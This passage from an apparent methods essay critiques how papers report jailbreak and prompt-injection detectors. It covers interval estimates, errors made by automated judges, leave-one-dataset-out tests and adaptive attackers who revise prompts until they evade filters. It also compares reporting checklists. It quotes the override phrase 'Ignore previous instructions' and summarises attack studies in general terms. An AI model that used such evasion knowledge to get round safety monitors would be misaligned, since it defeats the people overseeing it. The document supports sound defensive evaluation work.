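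When a count isn't zero, the report needs a confidence interval. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. Tehabsim and colleagues give a true-positive rate of 0.737 for the detector MTK on a family of persuasive prompts, where it caught 14 of 19 attacks. The exact interval is 49% to 91%. On another model, MTK caught 13 of 19, or 68%, so the apparent drop of five points is a difference of one prompt.

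Many papers calculate a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a formula based on the normal distribution. The Wilson interval is more reliable with small counts and also takes one line of code.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 19 attacks caught | 54% to 93% | 51% to 88% | 49% to 91% |
| 5 of 500 benign prompts flagged | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
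| 0 of 500 benign prompts flagged | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.7% |

The normal formula performs worst in the last row, where its interval has zero width and so implies certainty. The exact upper bound in that row is 0.7%, compared with 0.6% from the rule of three, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end. The interval in the middle row means that an operator who sees "FPR 1%" should plan for 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms per million benign prompts.

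Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true value. The normal formula's 95% intervals contained that value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the test cases with replacement, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Tehabsim and colleagues used the bootstrap for their error bars, which should do little harm for families of 500 prompts but probably makes the bars for families of 19, 37 and 44 too short. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for simple proportions, and Bayesian intervals for other measures such as F1.

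### Prompts that repeat one another

All these intervals assume independent test cases, but many safety datasets contain slight variations of the same attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists small and repetitive datasets among the field's common problems. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) finds that popular community collections rely on old templates, such as "Ignore previous instructions", and benign prompts as simple as a greeting. A guard that looks for a few keywords can score well on them.

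A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent cases such a set is worth. If *n* prompts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Take 500 attacks written from 25 templates, 20 per template. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 48 independent attacks. If the detector always catches either all or none of a template's prompts, they are worth 25. A detector that misses none of the 500 then has an upper bound of about 11% on its miss rate, rather than 0.6%. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower bound than 3/*n*.)

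Benign traffic is also grouped, because one person may send 50 similar prompts in a day. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a method that models the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. The usual adjustment to the normal formula failed on small tests. A simpler safeguard is to report the number of templates, harmful requests or users beside the number of prompts. Developers should also remove test prompts that nearly duplicate a shot, since recognising those shows only that the detector can match prompts to its examples.

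### Leaving out a whole dataset

Prompts from one dataset have a common style even after the developers remove duplicates. Fomin measured how much detectors profit from this, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In ordinary cross-validation, training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds.)

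| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In ordinary testing, the four probes look equally good and almost perfect. Leaving datasets out of training lowers the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points and shows differences between the models. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one AUROC, since a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for each probe. Pooling doesn't affect the results for single datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the FPR on Enron, a collection of business emails, was 0.8% when the probe had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. Detection of attacks from the Mosscap dataset fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, while accuracy on the Safeguard dataset barely changed.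 The samples differ somewhat within each of these comparisons. The threshold was also fixed at 0.5, so recalibration might recover some of the loss.

Eleven of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. Using the same kind of activations, a separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 89% of prompts. But accuracy also fell by 25 points on a dataset that was half malicious and half benign, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the AUROC. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise to new data failed to close it.

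Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama result. The interval is narrow because it treats 105,000 prompts as independent cases. A developer predicting how the probe will do on a new source of prompts has only 17 sources to go by, with accuracies from 43% to 99.6%.

In this kind of test, a few-shot detector's shots and benign examples must both come from different sources than the test prompts. AdvGuard's developers left out one attack family at a time and still caught 99.98% of attacks, but they drew the benign training and test prompts from the same collection. The FPR could therefore be higher on other traffic, as it could for the guard that Peng and colleagues trained and tested on WildChat. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, the Gate AI evaluation, which removes duplicates across datasets, leaves out one dataset at a time and uses a single low-FPR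 threshold throughout.

Fomin warns that the method can still overestimate a detector's performance if the datasets were made in similar ways, and that it does not measure performance against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### When the judge is wrong

Every rate so far is calculated as if the labels were correct, but most attack success rates (ASRs) rely on automated judges, which make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The published precision and recall imply that people judged 270 of the answers harmful, and we can use these figures to calculate the ASR each judge would have reported for the same answers.

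| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The prompted judges were small open models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current frontier model might do much better. But a paper that used the last judge could have reported an attack success rate of 3% with no defence.

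A judge's errors also distort comparisons, because their effect changes with the true rate. If a judge calls a share *a* of harmful answers harmful, and a share *b* of harmless ones, then

measured ASR = *a* × true ASR + *b* × (1 − true ASR)

For the HarmBench classifier, *a* is 97.4% and *b* works out at about 16%. Suppose a new detector cuts the true ASR from 45% to 2%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
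| True ASR | 45% | 2% |
| ASR according to the judge | 52.6% | 17.6% |
| Judge's ASR × 83.5% precision | 43.9% | 14.7% |

A 22-fold reduction looks threefold because nearly all the remaining "successes" are harmless answers that the judge labelled harmful. Gao suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This works tolerably in the first column, where the share of harmful answers matches the share in Gao's data. It fails in the second column because precision falls with the share of harmful answers, just as a detector's precision falls with the base rate. The judge's precision would be 11% after the update.

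Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical tests in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

This correctly gives 45% and 2%, but only if *a* and *b* are exactly right. The estimate of *b* comes from 326 harmless answers and has a 95% interval of about 12% to 20%. Over that range, the corrected ASR after the update could be anywhere from zero to nearly 7%. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes this uncertainty. Their formula can also be used to work out where extra human labels help most, which is on harmless answers when successes are rare.

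The judge's error rates may also change from one set of answers to another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to 1,040 answers, of which people had labelled 48 as successful attacks. A HarmBench classifier found only 27 of the 48 and wrongly labelled 6 other answers as successful, so *a* was 56% and *b* was 0.6%. The classifier overcounted in Gao's data and undercounted here, so a correction with Gao's figures would have made the result worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this risk when researchers compare two models using one pair of error rates for both. The resulting error is largest when *a* and *b* are close, because the correction divides by their difference.

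A total close to the true count doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. In the same 1,040 answers, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 successes when the true number was 48, but only 13 of those 58 were actual successes. The cutoff also affects the ASR. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will produce a false positive. Some attacks sample many answers to the same request and stop when the judge accepts one. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success". In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give an example in which such an attack looked like the strongest tested but had the lowest attack success rate after correction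 for the judge's precision. They advise collecting several accepted answers per request instead of stopping at the first. When a defence leaves only a few dozen apparent successes, researchers can read them all and remove the false positives by hand.

Wrong labels affect a detector's own error rates in a similar way. Suppose a test takes its harmful cases from a judge with a precision of 83.5%, and the detector flags 90% of the truly harmful cases and 5% of the others. Its measured TPR is

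0.835 × 90% + 0.165 × 5% ≈ 76%

A few attacks mislabeled as benign can make a low FPR look much higher. If 0.5% of the "benign" prompts are really attacks, a detector with a TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 0.1% appears to have an FPR of 0.55%, and most of its apparent false positives are attacks it correctly flagged.

Developers often find attacks mislabeled as benign when they read the false alarms, and they correct those labels. But checking only the detector's apparent mistakes can only improve its results, because nobody looks for attacks that both the detector and the original labels missed. It is fairer to also check a random sample of unflagged prompts and to hide the detector's decisions from the labelers.

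## What papers say about attackers who adapt

Developers can reduce most of the errors described so far by testing on more prompts, drawing several sets of shots or checking the labels. These measures don't help against an attacker who studies the detector and keeps changing the attack until it gets through. Papers on detectors usually mention such attackers, but the mention can be in a footnote or the last lines of the related work, far from the detection rates it qualifies.

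### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

The TPR from a static test is an average over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing defences on a wide range of existing attacks and on adaptive ones.

Suppose two detectors are tested on equal numbers of prompts from 20 attack families. One flags every prompt from 19 families and none from the other. The second flags 95% of the prompts in every family. Both have a true-positive rate of 95%. An attacker who tries each family in turn, and can see which prompts the system blocks, will find the family that the first detector misses within 20 attempts and can then use it every time. Against the second detector, the same attacker needs about 20 attempts for each success, if the outcomes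 are independent.

The TPR for each attack family shows this difference. If the attacks in every family work when the detector misses them, an attacker who can choose among the families faces a TPR no higher than the lowest in the table. It may be even lower, because attackers can also invent new attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, although most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters that screen text for attacks. According to the paper, these filters could have caught many of the successful prompts only with lower thresholds, which would have greatly increased false positives.

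### Where four papers put the limit

The table compares four of the papers discussed in earlier sections.

| Paper | Where the limit appears | What it says | Claim in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | end of the related work | attackers who know the method may design attacks around it | ASR reduced more than 240-fold, or 15-fold on altered attacks |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | footnote on an intermediate system | experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks | strong protection in over 1,700 hours of testing |
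| Kramár and colleagues | introduction | the techniques do little against adaptive attacks | probes tested on several shifts, including "adaptive red teaming" |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | threat model, before the results | the attacker does not adapt | detectors miss some attack families at low FPRs |

None of the four abstracts mentions the limit in the third column. The omission matters most for Peng and colleagues, because readers will naturally take a 240-fold reduction as a measure of protection. Neither that figure nor the 15-fold figure for altered attacks measures protection against attackers who adapt, because all the attacks were fixed in advance.

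Their acknowledgement is in the last two sentences of the related work, after a survey of jailbreaking methods, and ends with a call for more research. It begins with the word "Crucially", but neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions the point.

The wording is also more tentative than the paper's evidence warrants. Peng and colleagues cite how quickly attackers broke earlier defences as a reason for rapid response, and that speed suggests that somebody would probably get past their best guard too. They could have stated the limit with the result by writing that the ASR fell 240-fold "on attacks prepared without access to the defence". But they never claim that the guard is robust, and their conclusion calls rapid response only "potentially promising".

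*Constitutional Classifiers++* has much stronger evidence, because testers in Anthropic's bounty programme could try again after each failure. The paper also begins with weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the company's previous system. It bases its claim about the final system on 1,736 hours of testing, in which no tester got detailed answers to all eight target questions with a single method.

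If discoveries came at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would be compatible, at the 95% level, with about one discovery every 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half. The calculation also assumes that future attackers are no more skilled than the testers, which the footnote gives good reason to doubt.

The footnote concerns the two-stage cascade that preceded the final system. According to the main text, no single jailbreak got answers to all the target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to the footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, though this "required substantial effort and automated tools". The two statements may not strictly contradict, because the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, not all. But a reader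 who skipped the footnote would think too highly of the cascade, so the main sentence should have included the words "in the bounty programme".

The experts' success also affects how much confidence to place in the final system. Bounty testers had found no method that got the cascade to answer every question, and they sent the final system only about a third as many queries. The account of the final system doesn't say whether the outside experts also attacked it. The acknowledgements thank two government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing "various versions", but don't say which versions or what they found.

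In their abstract, Kramár and colleagues list adaptive red teaming among their tests. Red teaming means trying to break a system, and "adaptive" suggests an attacker who learns from failure. But in the dataset they used, a language model rewrites each harmful request once, without feedback on whether the detector flagged it.

The researchers explain this choice in an appendix. They first built an attacker that took up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests. It did no better than repeating the first turn independently, so they kept only the first turn. They then used the program-search system AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Tuning the instructions is a form of adaptation, but the finished test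 is closer to "automated red teaming", its label in one of the paper's tables.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.5% of the requests rewritten by this limited attacker, compared with 8.6% of the plain short attacks. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten requests. The introduction states that the techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", which is the bluntest statement about adaptive attackers in the four papers. The limitations paragraph in the conclusion covers other matters, such as wide error bars and the focus on inputs, but doesn't mention adaptive attackers.

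Tehabsim and colleagues are the most precise about the attacker they study. Before giving any results, they define the attacker as someone who submits published jailbreaks without access to the detector and without optimising against it. They cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about detectors of this kind evaded them, call that a stronger threat, and exclude it from their study. Their later list of limitations doesn't repeat this exclusion.

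The restriction hardly affects the study's main finding, a detection failure, because an attacker who adapts can still submit the published prompts and so do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the detector MTK catches one SAA prompt in 500 on Llama-3, it will do no better against a stronger attacker. The restriction does matter for the high TPRs in the same study. MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3, but this is little evidence of its TPR against someone who modifies AutoDAN to evade MTK.

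### How far attack success rises in one direct comparison

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven published defences and on an undefended model. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as banking or booking travel while reading material that may contain an attacker's instructions. The static attacks are fixed in advance, while automated methods generate the adaptive ones and revise them based on what the agent does.

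For each defence, He and colleagues compared the highest attack success rate (ASR) among static attacks with the highest among adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average over defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that looked strongest against static attacks had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

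Attack success very probably rises when attackers adapt, but the 20-point gap is a poor estimate of how much. The static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. He and colleagues call the 40 cases a "vulnerable subset" and rebuilt it for each model. If they chose cases in which the model was easier to attack, the static ASR on those 40 would have been above 21.7%, and part of the gap would come from the choice of cases. Reporting that static ASR would show how large that part is.

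Taking the highest of several measured rates also inflates the result, especially in a small test. Suppose six attacks each have a true ASR of 30%. If their sampling errors are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 39% on 40 cases but only 33% on 420. The errors are probably correlated when all the attacks use the same cases, which would reduce the inflation. Even a single measured ASR of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% interval of 34% to 66%.

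He and colleagues proposed a new defence, RETA, so finding a large gap for existing defences supported their case for it. To their credit, they also tested RETA against six adaptive attacks, and they report an ASR below 10% for each. On 40 cases, that means at most three successes, and three successes are compatible with a true ASR of up to about 20%. RETA's average ASRs of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models match seven and nine successes in 240 attempts, which is consistent with running all six attacks on 40 cases each. Those counts would have been more informative than percentages with two decimal places.

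The gap could also be too small. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including all seven of these, and report success rates well above 41.8% for the seven. The models, benchmarks and effort differed, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. But an ASR from an adaptive test shows only what its attackers achieved with the time and tools they had, and better attackers may achieve more.

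### What static tests can support

Researchers disagree about how much a paper can claim without an adaptive test. Nasr and colleagues take the stricter view. In computer security, a defence counts as robust only if strong attackers who know how it works can't reliably beat it. Static collections of attacks are small, and developers often build their defences from similar examples, so a defence may score well because it was built for attacks like those in the test. Real attackers will try attacks outside the collection. Nasr and colleagues add that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

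On this view, no experiment can prove that a defence is robust. Researchers can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that they failed. Nasr and colleagues ask the inventors of a defence to spend some time attacking it by hand, because inventors often know best where it is weak. They also ask inventors to make it easy for others to attack the defence. Automated attacks are not enough. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

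It is difficult to judge whether researchers have tried hard enough to break a detector. The ten-turn attacker that Kramár and colleagues discarded shows that an attack can be elaborate but weak, and surviving it would have been little evidence that a detector is robust. Researchers who test their own detector also have a reason to stop early, because breaking it may leave them with nothing to publish.

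A report of a successful attack can also leave out how hard the attack was, which is what an operator most needs to know. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard this was. The difficulty matters because a detector that increases the time a jailbreak takes from one minute to forty hours will stop most people, even if a determined expert can still get through.

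Tehabsim and colleagues argue that static tests are useful for finding failures. If a detector misses published attacks, its developers can learn this with little effort, before anyone adapts to it. Jia and colleagues, who otherwise agree with Nasr and colleagues, report two problems that can be shown without an adaptive attack. Some recent detectors failed against existing attacks in certain scenarios, and detectors with high AUROCs often had high false-positive or false-negative rates. Static tests are also easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same prompts before and after an update to see whether the detector has lost earlier protection.

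They can also support narrower positive claims. Many people who misuse a model will copy a jailbreak from the internet, so a detector that catches copies has some value. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence because they can block unsophisticated attacks. A paper's claim then has to be limited to copies of named attacks at a stated FPR, including in the abstract.

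Rapid response, as Peng and colleagues describe it, assumes that attackers will sometimes beat the detector, so it depends more on how quickly the developer can recover. It works only if each successful attack does little harm and the developer soon notices it and blocks similar ones. It also helps if most people who find jailbreaks report them and use methods like those of malicious attackers. A low attack success rate on a benchmark does not show that any of these conditions holds.

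Neither kind of test described so far measures this recovery well. RapidResponseBench tests one update against attacks prepared in advance. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study faced defences that did not change. A better test would run in rounds. In each round, attackers would break the detector, the developer would notice and update it, and the attackers, who would know about the update, would try again. The results would include the hours or queries between successes and the number of harmful answers obtained before each update. If the time between successes grew with each round, that would directly support the claim for rapid response, even if attackers could still break the detector.

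The stricter rule seems right for any paper that uses the word "robust" or claims that a detector makes a system safe from attack. Applying it to every paper would discard useful work, including the retest by Tehabsim and colleagues. A static test is enough to show that a detector fails on a family of attacks or catches most copies of those attacks. It isn't enough to rank two detectors by the protection they give, because the one with the higher static TPR may be easier to evade.

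### What an informative statement contains

A useful statement about adaptive attacks begins with what the attacker knows. "Adaptive attacks may reduce performance" is true of every detector, so readers learn nothing from it about the one being reported. He et al. assume an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. For a few-shot detector, the statement should also specify whether the attacker knows the shots, the calibration data and the threshold, because an attacker might know the general method from a paper without knowing which ten examples the developers used.

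Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's parameters and internal states, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. An outsider attacking a detector may see its score, a refusal or nothing at all. If flags go only to a human reviewer and the user gets a normal reply, attackers can't easily tell which attempts succeeded. A test that gives them this information may overstate their success against such a system. If the system refuses immediately, a test that withholds the information won't apply, because a refusal shows the attacker that the attempt was caught.

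The budget should include hours, queries, the number of people and their experience. Experience matters because experts succeeded against Anthropic's cascade where the bounty testers had not. If the operator would close an account after a certain number of flags, the statement should include whether the testers faced the same limit. In the earlier example, the attacker might have set off 19 flags before finding the first detector's gap.

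Adaptive tests have to use the same detection threshold as the main results. Otherwise, developers could lower the threshold for the adaptive test and report a high TPR without reporting the false positives that come with it. Jia and colleagues' advice to report false-positive and false-negative rates, rather than AUROC alone, therefore applies equally to adaptive and static tests.

The statement should then give the result, including any successful attacks, and list the important kinds of attack that nobody tried. It can describe these in general terms, such as "automated search with access to scores", without publishing a working method. It should also say which claim the limitation narrows. Tehabsim and colleagues do most of this for an attacker who doesn't adapt. Peng and colleagues name a possible weakness but don't connect it to their 240-fold result.

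Take an invented detector built from ten shots, with a TPR of 92% on six published attacks at an FPR of 1%. Its paper contains this sentence:

"Our detector may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which we leave to future work."

If nobody has tried to beat the detector, the developers can still be specific:

"Our TPR of 92% applies only to copies of six attacks published before we built the detector. Nobody has tried to get past it while knowing how it works, seeing its decisions or being able to revise a failed prompt."

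This requires no further experiments. It tells the reader what the 92% refers to and which attackers are missing from the test. With a week to spare, the developers could run a small adaptive test and write something better:

"Two of us, who knew how the detector worked and had seen all ten shots, spent 40 hours and 3,000 queries trying to get past it at the threshold used for our main results. We could see whether it blocked each prompt, but not the score. We found an attack that obtained harmful answers to 31 of 50 new requests. We did not test automated search, attackers who can see scores, or an updated detector. Our TPR of 92% therefore describes published attacks and should not be read as protection against people who target this detector."

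The result of 31 successes out of 50 is more useful to an operator than the 92%, although it is embarrassing to print. If the two developers had found nothing, the same details would let a reader judge how strong the evidence for the detector was. In either case, the abstract needs a short version of these details beside the headline figure, such as "92% of prompts from six published attacks, none of them adapted to the detector".

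## Reporting checklists from medicine, machine learning and AI evaluation

A busy reviewer may not notice when a paper leaves its benign test set undescribed or puts its main limitation in a footnote. Medical researchers had the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests, and in 2003 they published a checklist of what every such study should report. Machine-learning conferences and AI policy researchers have since written their own checklists. Few of these cover safety detectors, but developers could adopt many of the items almost unchanged.

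### Treating a detector as a diagnostic test

Researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by giving it to a group of people, using a more reliable method to find out who has the disease, and counting the test's errors. Evaluating a detector works the same way, with prompts in place of people. A medical test's sensitivity is its TPR, and its specificity is one minus its FPR. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report of a diagnostic test evaluation should contain.

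Four of the STARD items concern how researchers found their participants, including whether they took a consecutive series, a random sample or a convenience sample (whoever was easy to recruit). Anthropic's 5,000 Claude.ai conversations were a random sample of the traffic its classifiers would face. The 200 Dolly prompts behind the failed thresholds in Tehabsim and colleagues' retest were closer to a convenience sample. STARD allows convenience samples, but researchers have to label them as such.

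Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study whose only controls are healthy people may not predict how a test performs in a clinic. STARD therefore includes an item on the other diagnoses found among people without the disease. For a detector, the equivalent would be a count of benign prompts by type, such as chemistry homework, violent fiction and questions from security researchers. A paper that tested no such prompts would have to report zero, which readers would notice more easily than an omission.

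According to the same article, a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. The same applies to detectors that work in stages. If a first filter removes the obvious attacks, the second detector receives only the subtle ones, and its TPR on a standard collection of jailbreaks will probably overstate how well it performs in use. STARD's item on the test's intended use and role would show whether the developers had measured the detector in the position where they plan to use it.

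Researchers must also describe the reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the disease. In a jailbreak study this is usually a human label or an automated judge. STARD distinguishes between thresholds for the test itself that researchers fixed in advance and exploratory ones they chose after looking at the results. Either is permissible if researchers report which kind they used.

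Another item covers results that are neither positive nor negative. Suppose a prompted language model screens 1,000 benign prompts, flags 10, and gives no clear yes or no on another 30. Its FPR is 1% if the system lets those 30 through and 4% if it blocks them. If the researchers drop the 30 without saying so, readers won't know that the FPR depends on how they are handled.

STARD also requires a diagram showing how many participants entered and left the study at each stage. Such a diagram would have made it hard to overlook the 58 jailbreaks that Yang and colleagues left out of AdaptiveGuard's test.

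Finally, researchers report the full table of counts, along with estimates of accuracy and their confidence intervals. For an invented detector, the table might be:

| | Attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 495 |

These four numbers give a TPR of 92%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 81% to 97%, and an FPR of 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. Readers can also use them to calculate precision for any base rate. The detector's accuracy, 98.4%, is much less useful on its own, because a detector that caught 41 of the 50 attacks and raised no false alarms would have the same accuracy.

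In September 2025 Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of the checklist for AI, which the EQUATOR Network lists as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, including 14 specific to AI and four revised from older ones, according to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, which maps another study's plans to the guideline. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* notes that much of the earlier evidence for diagnostic algorithms appeared without guidance written for AI. STARD 2015, for instance, has no separate item on training examples, which is a serious gap for a detector built from ten of them.

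### Where the comparison with medicine ends

A blood test that catches 92% of cases this year should catch about the same share next year among similar patients. A virus may mutate in a way that the test misses, but only by chance. An attacker, however, can revise a prompt that fails, try again and tell other people what worked.

None of STARD's 30 items covers people who try to defeat the test. Developers could follow every item, test only on copies of old jailbreaks, and publish a true-positive rate that is obsolete within a week. STARD is a better guide to measuring false positives, since benign users, like patients, aren't trying to defeat the test.

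Openness is also riskier here than it usually is in medicine. STARD requires enough detail about the test for someone else to replicate it. For a few-shot detector, that would include the shots and the threshold, both of which an attacker could use.

STARD also depends on researchers having an acceptable way to find out who is ill. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone yet has labels of that quality for strategic deception by AI models. A developer could name the labelling method, as STARD requires, and still report a TPR that nobody can interpret.

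### REFORMS and the population behind a claim

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. It is for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Strictly, it excludes papers that mainly introduce new methods, which include most papers on new detectors, but Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it may still help with methods papers.

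Kapoor and colleagues explain the exclusion by noting that researchers who develop methods often compete on a shared benchmark, so a checklist for them might not require them to state what population the results describe. Scientific claims and FPRs both need a specified population. REFORMS therefore has separate items for the population of interest, the data source, and the reasons for thinking that the source represents the population. A developer who listed "customers of a bank's help line" as the population and "WildChat" as the source would have to explain why WildChat represents those customers.

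They also warn that a larger sample from an unrepresentative source narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias. If a guard refuses 0.2% of filtered chat prompts but 0.6% of a product's real benign traffic, a test on one million filtered prompts would give an interval of about 0.19% to 0.21%. That narrow interval would exclude the 0.6% rate that matters to the operator.

Three items deal with data leakage, in which a model trains on information that would not be available in practice. Researchers must show that every step of building the model used only training data, that related cases were not divided between the training and test sets, and that each input is legitimate for the task. In medicine, the second item means keeping all of one patient's samples in the same set.

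That second item matters for few-shot detectors because developers often generate many variants of each example. Suppose a developer has ten real jailbreaks, generates 100 variants of each, and then sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 variants for testing. Each jailbreak will have about 80 variants in the training data and 20 in the test data. The resulting TPR measures how well the detector recognises more variants of jailbreaks it was trained on. To test it on new jailbreaks, the developer would have to set aside some of the ten originals before generating variants.

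REFORMS also requires authors to justify their baselines, explain how they tuned their settings and name contexts where they do not expect their findings to hold. A vague sentence can satisfy a general request for limitations more easily than it can satisfy this last item.

### The NeurIPS and ACL rules

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS includes a checklist of 16 questions in its 2026 paper template and rejects papers without review if they omit it. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The second question is "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" Its guidance mentions limitations such as strong assumptions and tests on only a few datasets or with few runs.

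The first question, whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper contributes, may help readers of detector papers more. Under the guidance, these parts should include "important assumptions and limitations", so a paper with a headline TPR from a static test should mention in the abstract that the attacks were fixed in advance.

The seventh question is whether authors give "error bars suitably and correctly defined or other appropriate information about the statistical significance". They should say what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The guidance also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, if a detector flags one of 500 benign prompts, the normal formula gives its FPR a 95% interval of −0.2% to 0.6%, while the Wilson interval is 0.04% to 1.1%.

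None of the 16 questions is specifically about false positives, baselines or attackers. One about experimental details covers how authors split their data and chose their settings, which would include a detector's threshold. Another, about computing resources, covers whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. An honest answer could alert readers to extensive tuning.

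ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several conferences on language processing, has a shorter and stricter rule. Authors must discuss the limitations of their work in a dedicated section titled "Limitations", and papers without one "will be desk rejected". The section was optional until December 2023. It goes at the end of the paper and doesn't count towards the page limit.

The limitations section also "should not introduce new methods, analysis, or results". This usefully prevents developers who deliberately broke their own detector from leaving that result until the limitations. But it also makes it natural to keep every limitation at the end of the paper, far from the figures it qualifies. The NeurIPS guidance on abstracts is better on this point, and a developer can follow both.

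### STREAM and reports on new models

Companies often describe their safety tests in the model reports they publish with new models, and conference rules don't cover these reports. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for them, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The first version covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and they say it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. They also stress that the standard assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a weak test could score well if its developers described it fully.

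Several STREAM items apply to detectors. If a language model grades the answers, the report should identify it, describe the grading process and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. A paper that uses a judge to calculate attack success rates should include the same information. STREAM also requires the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. With these details, readers of a detector paper could tell whether the protected model's own refusals contributed to a low attack success rate.

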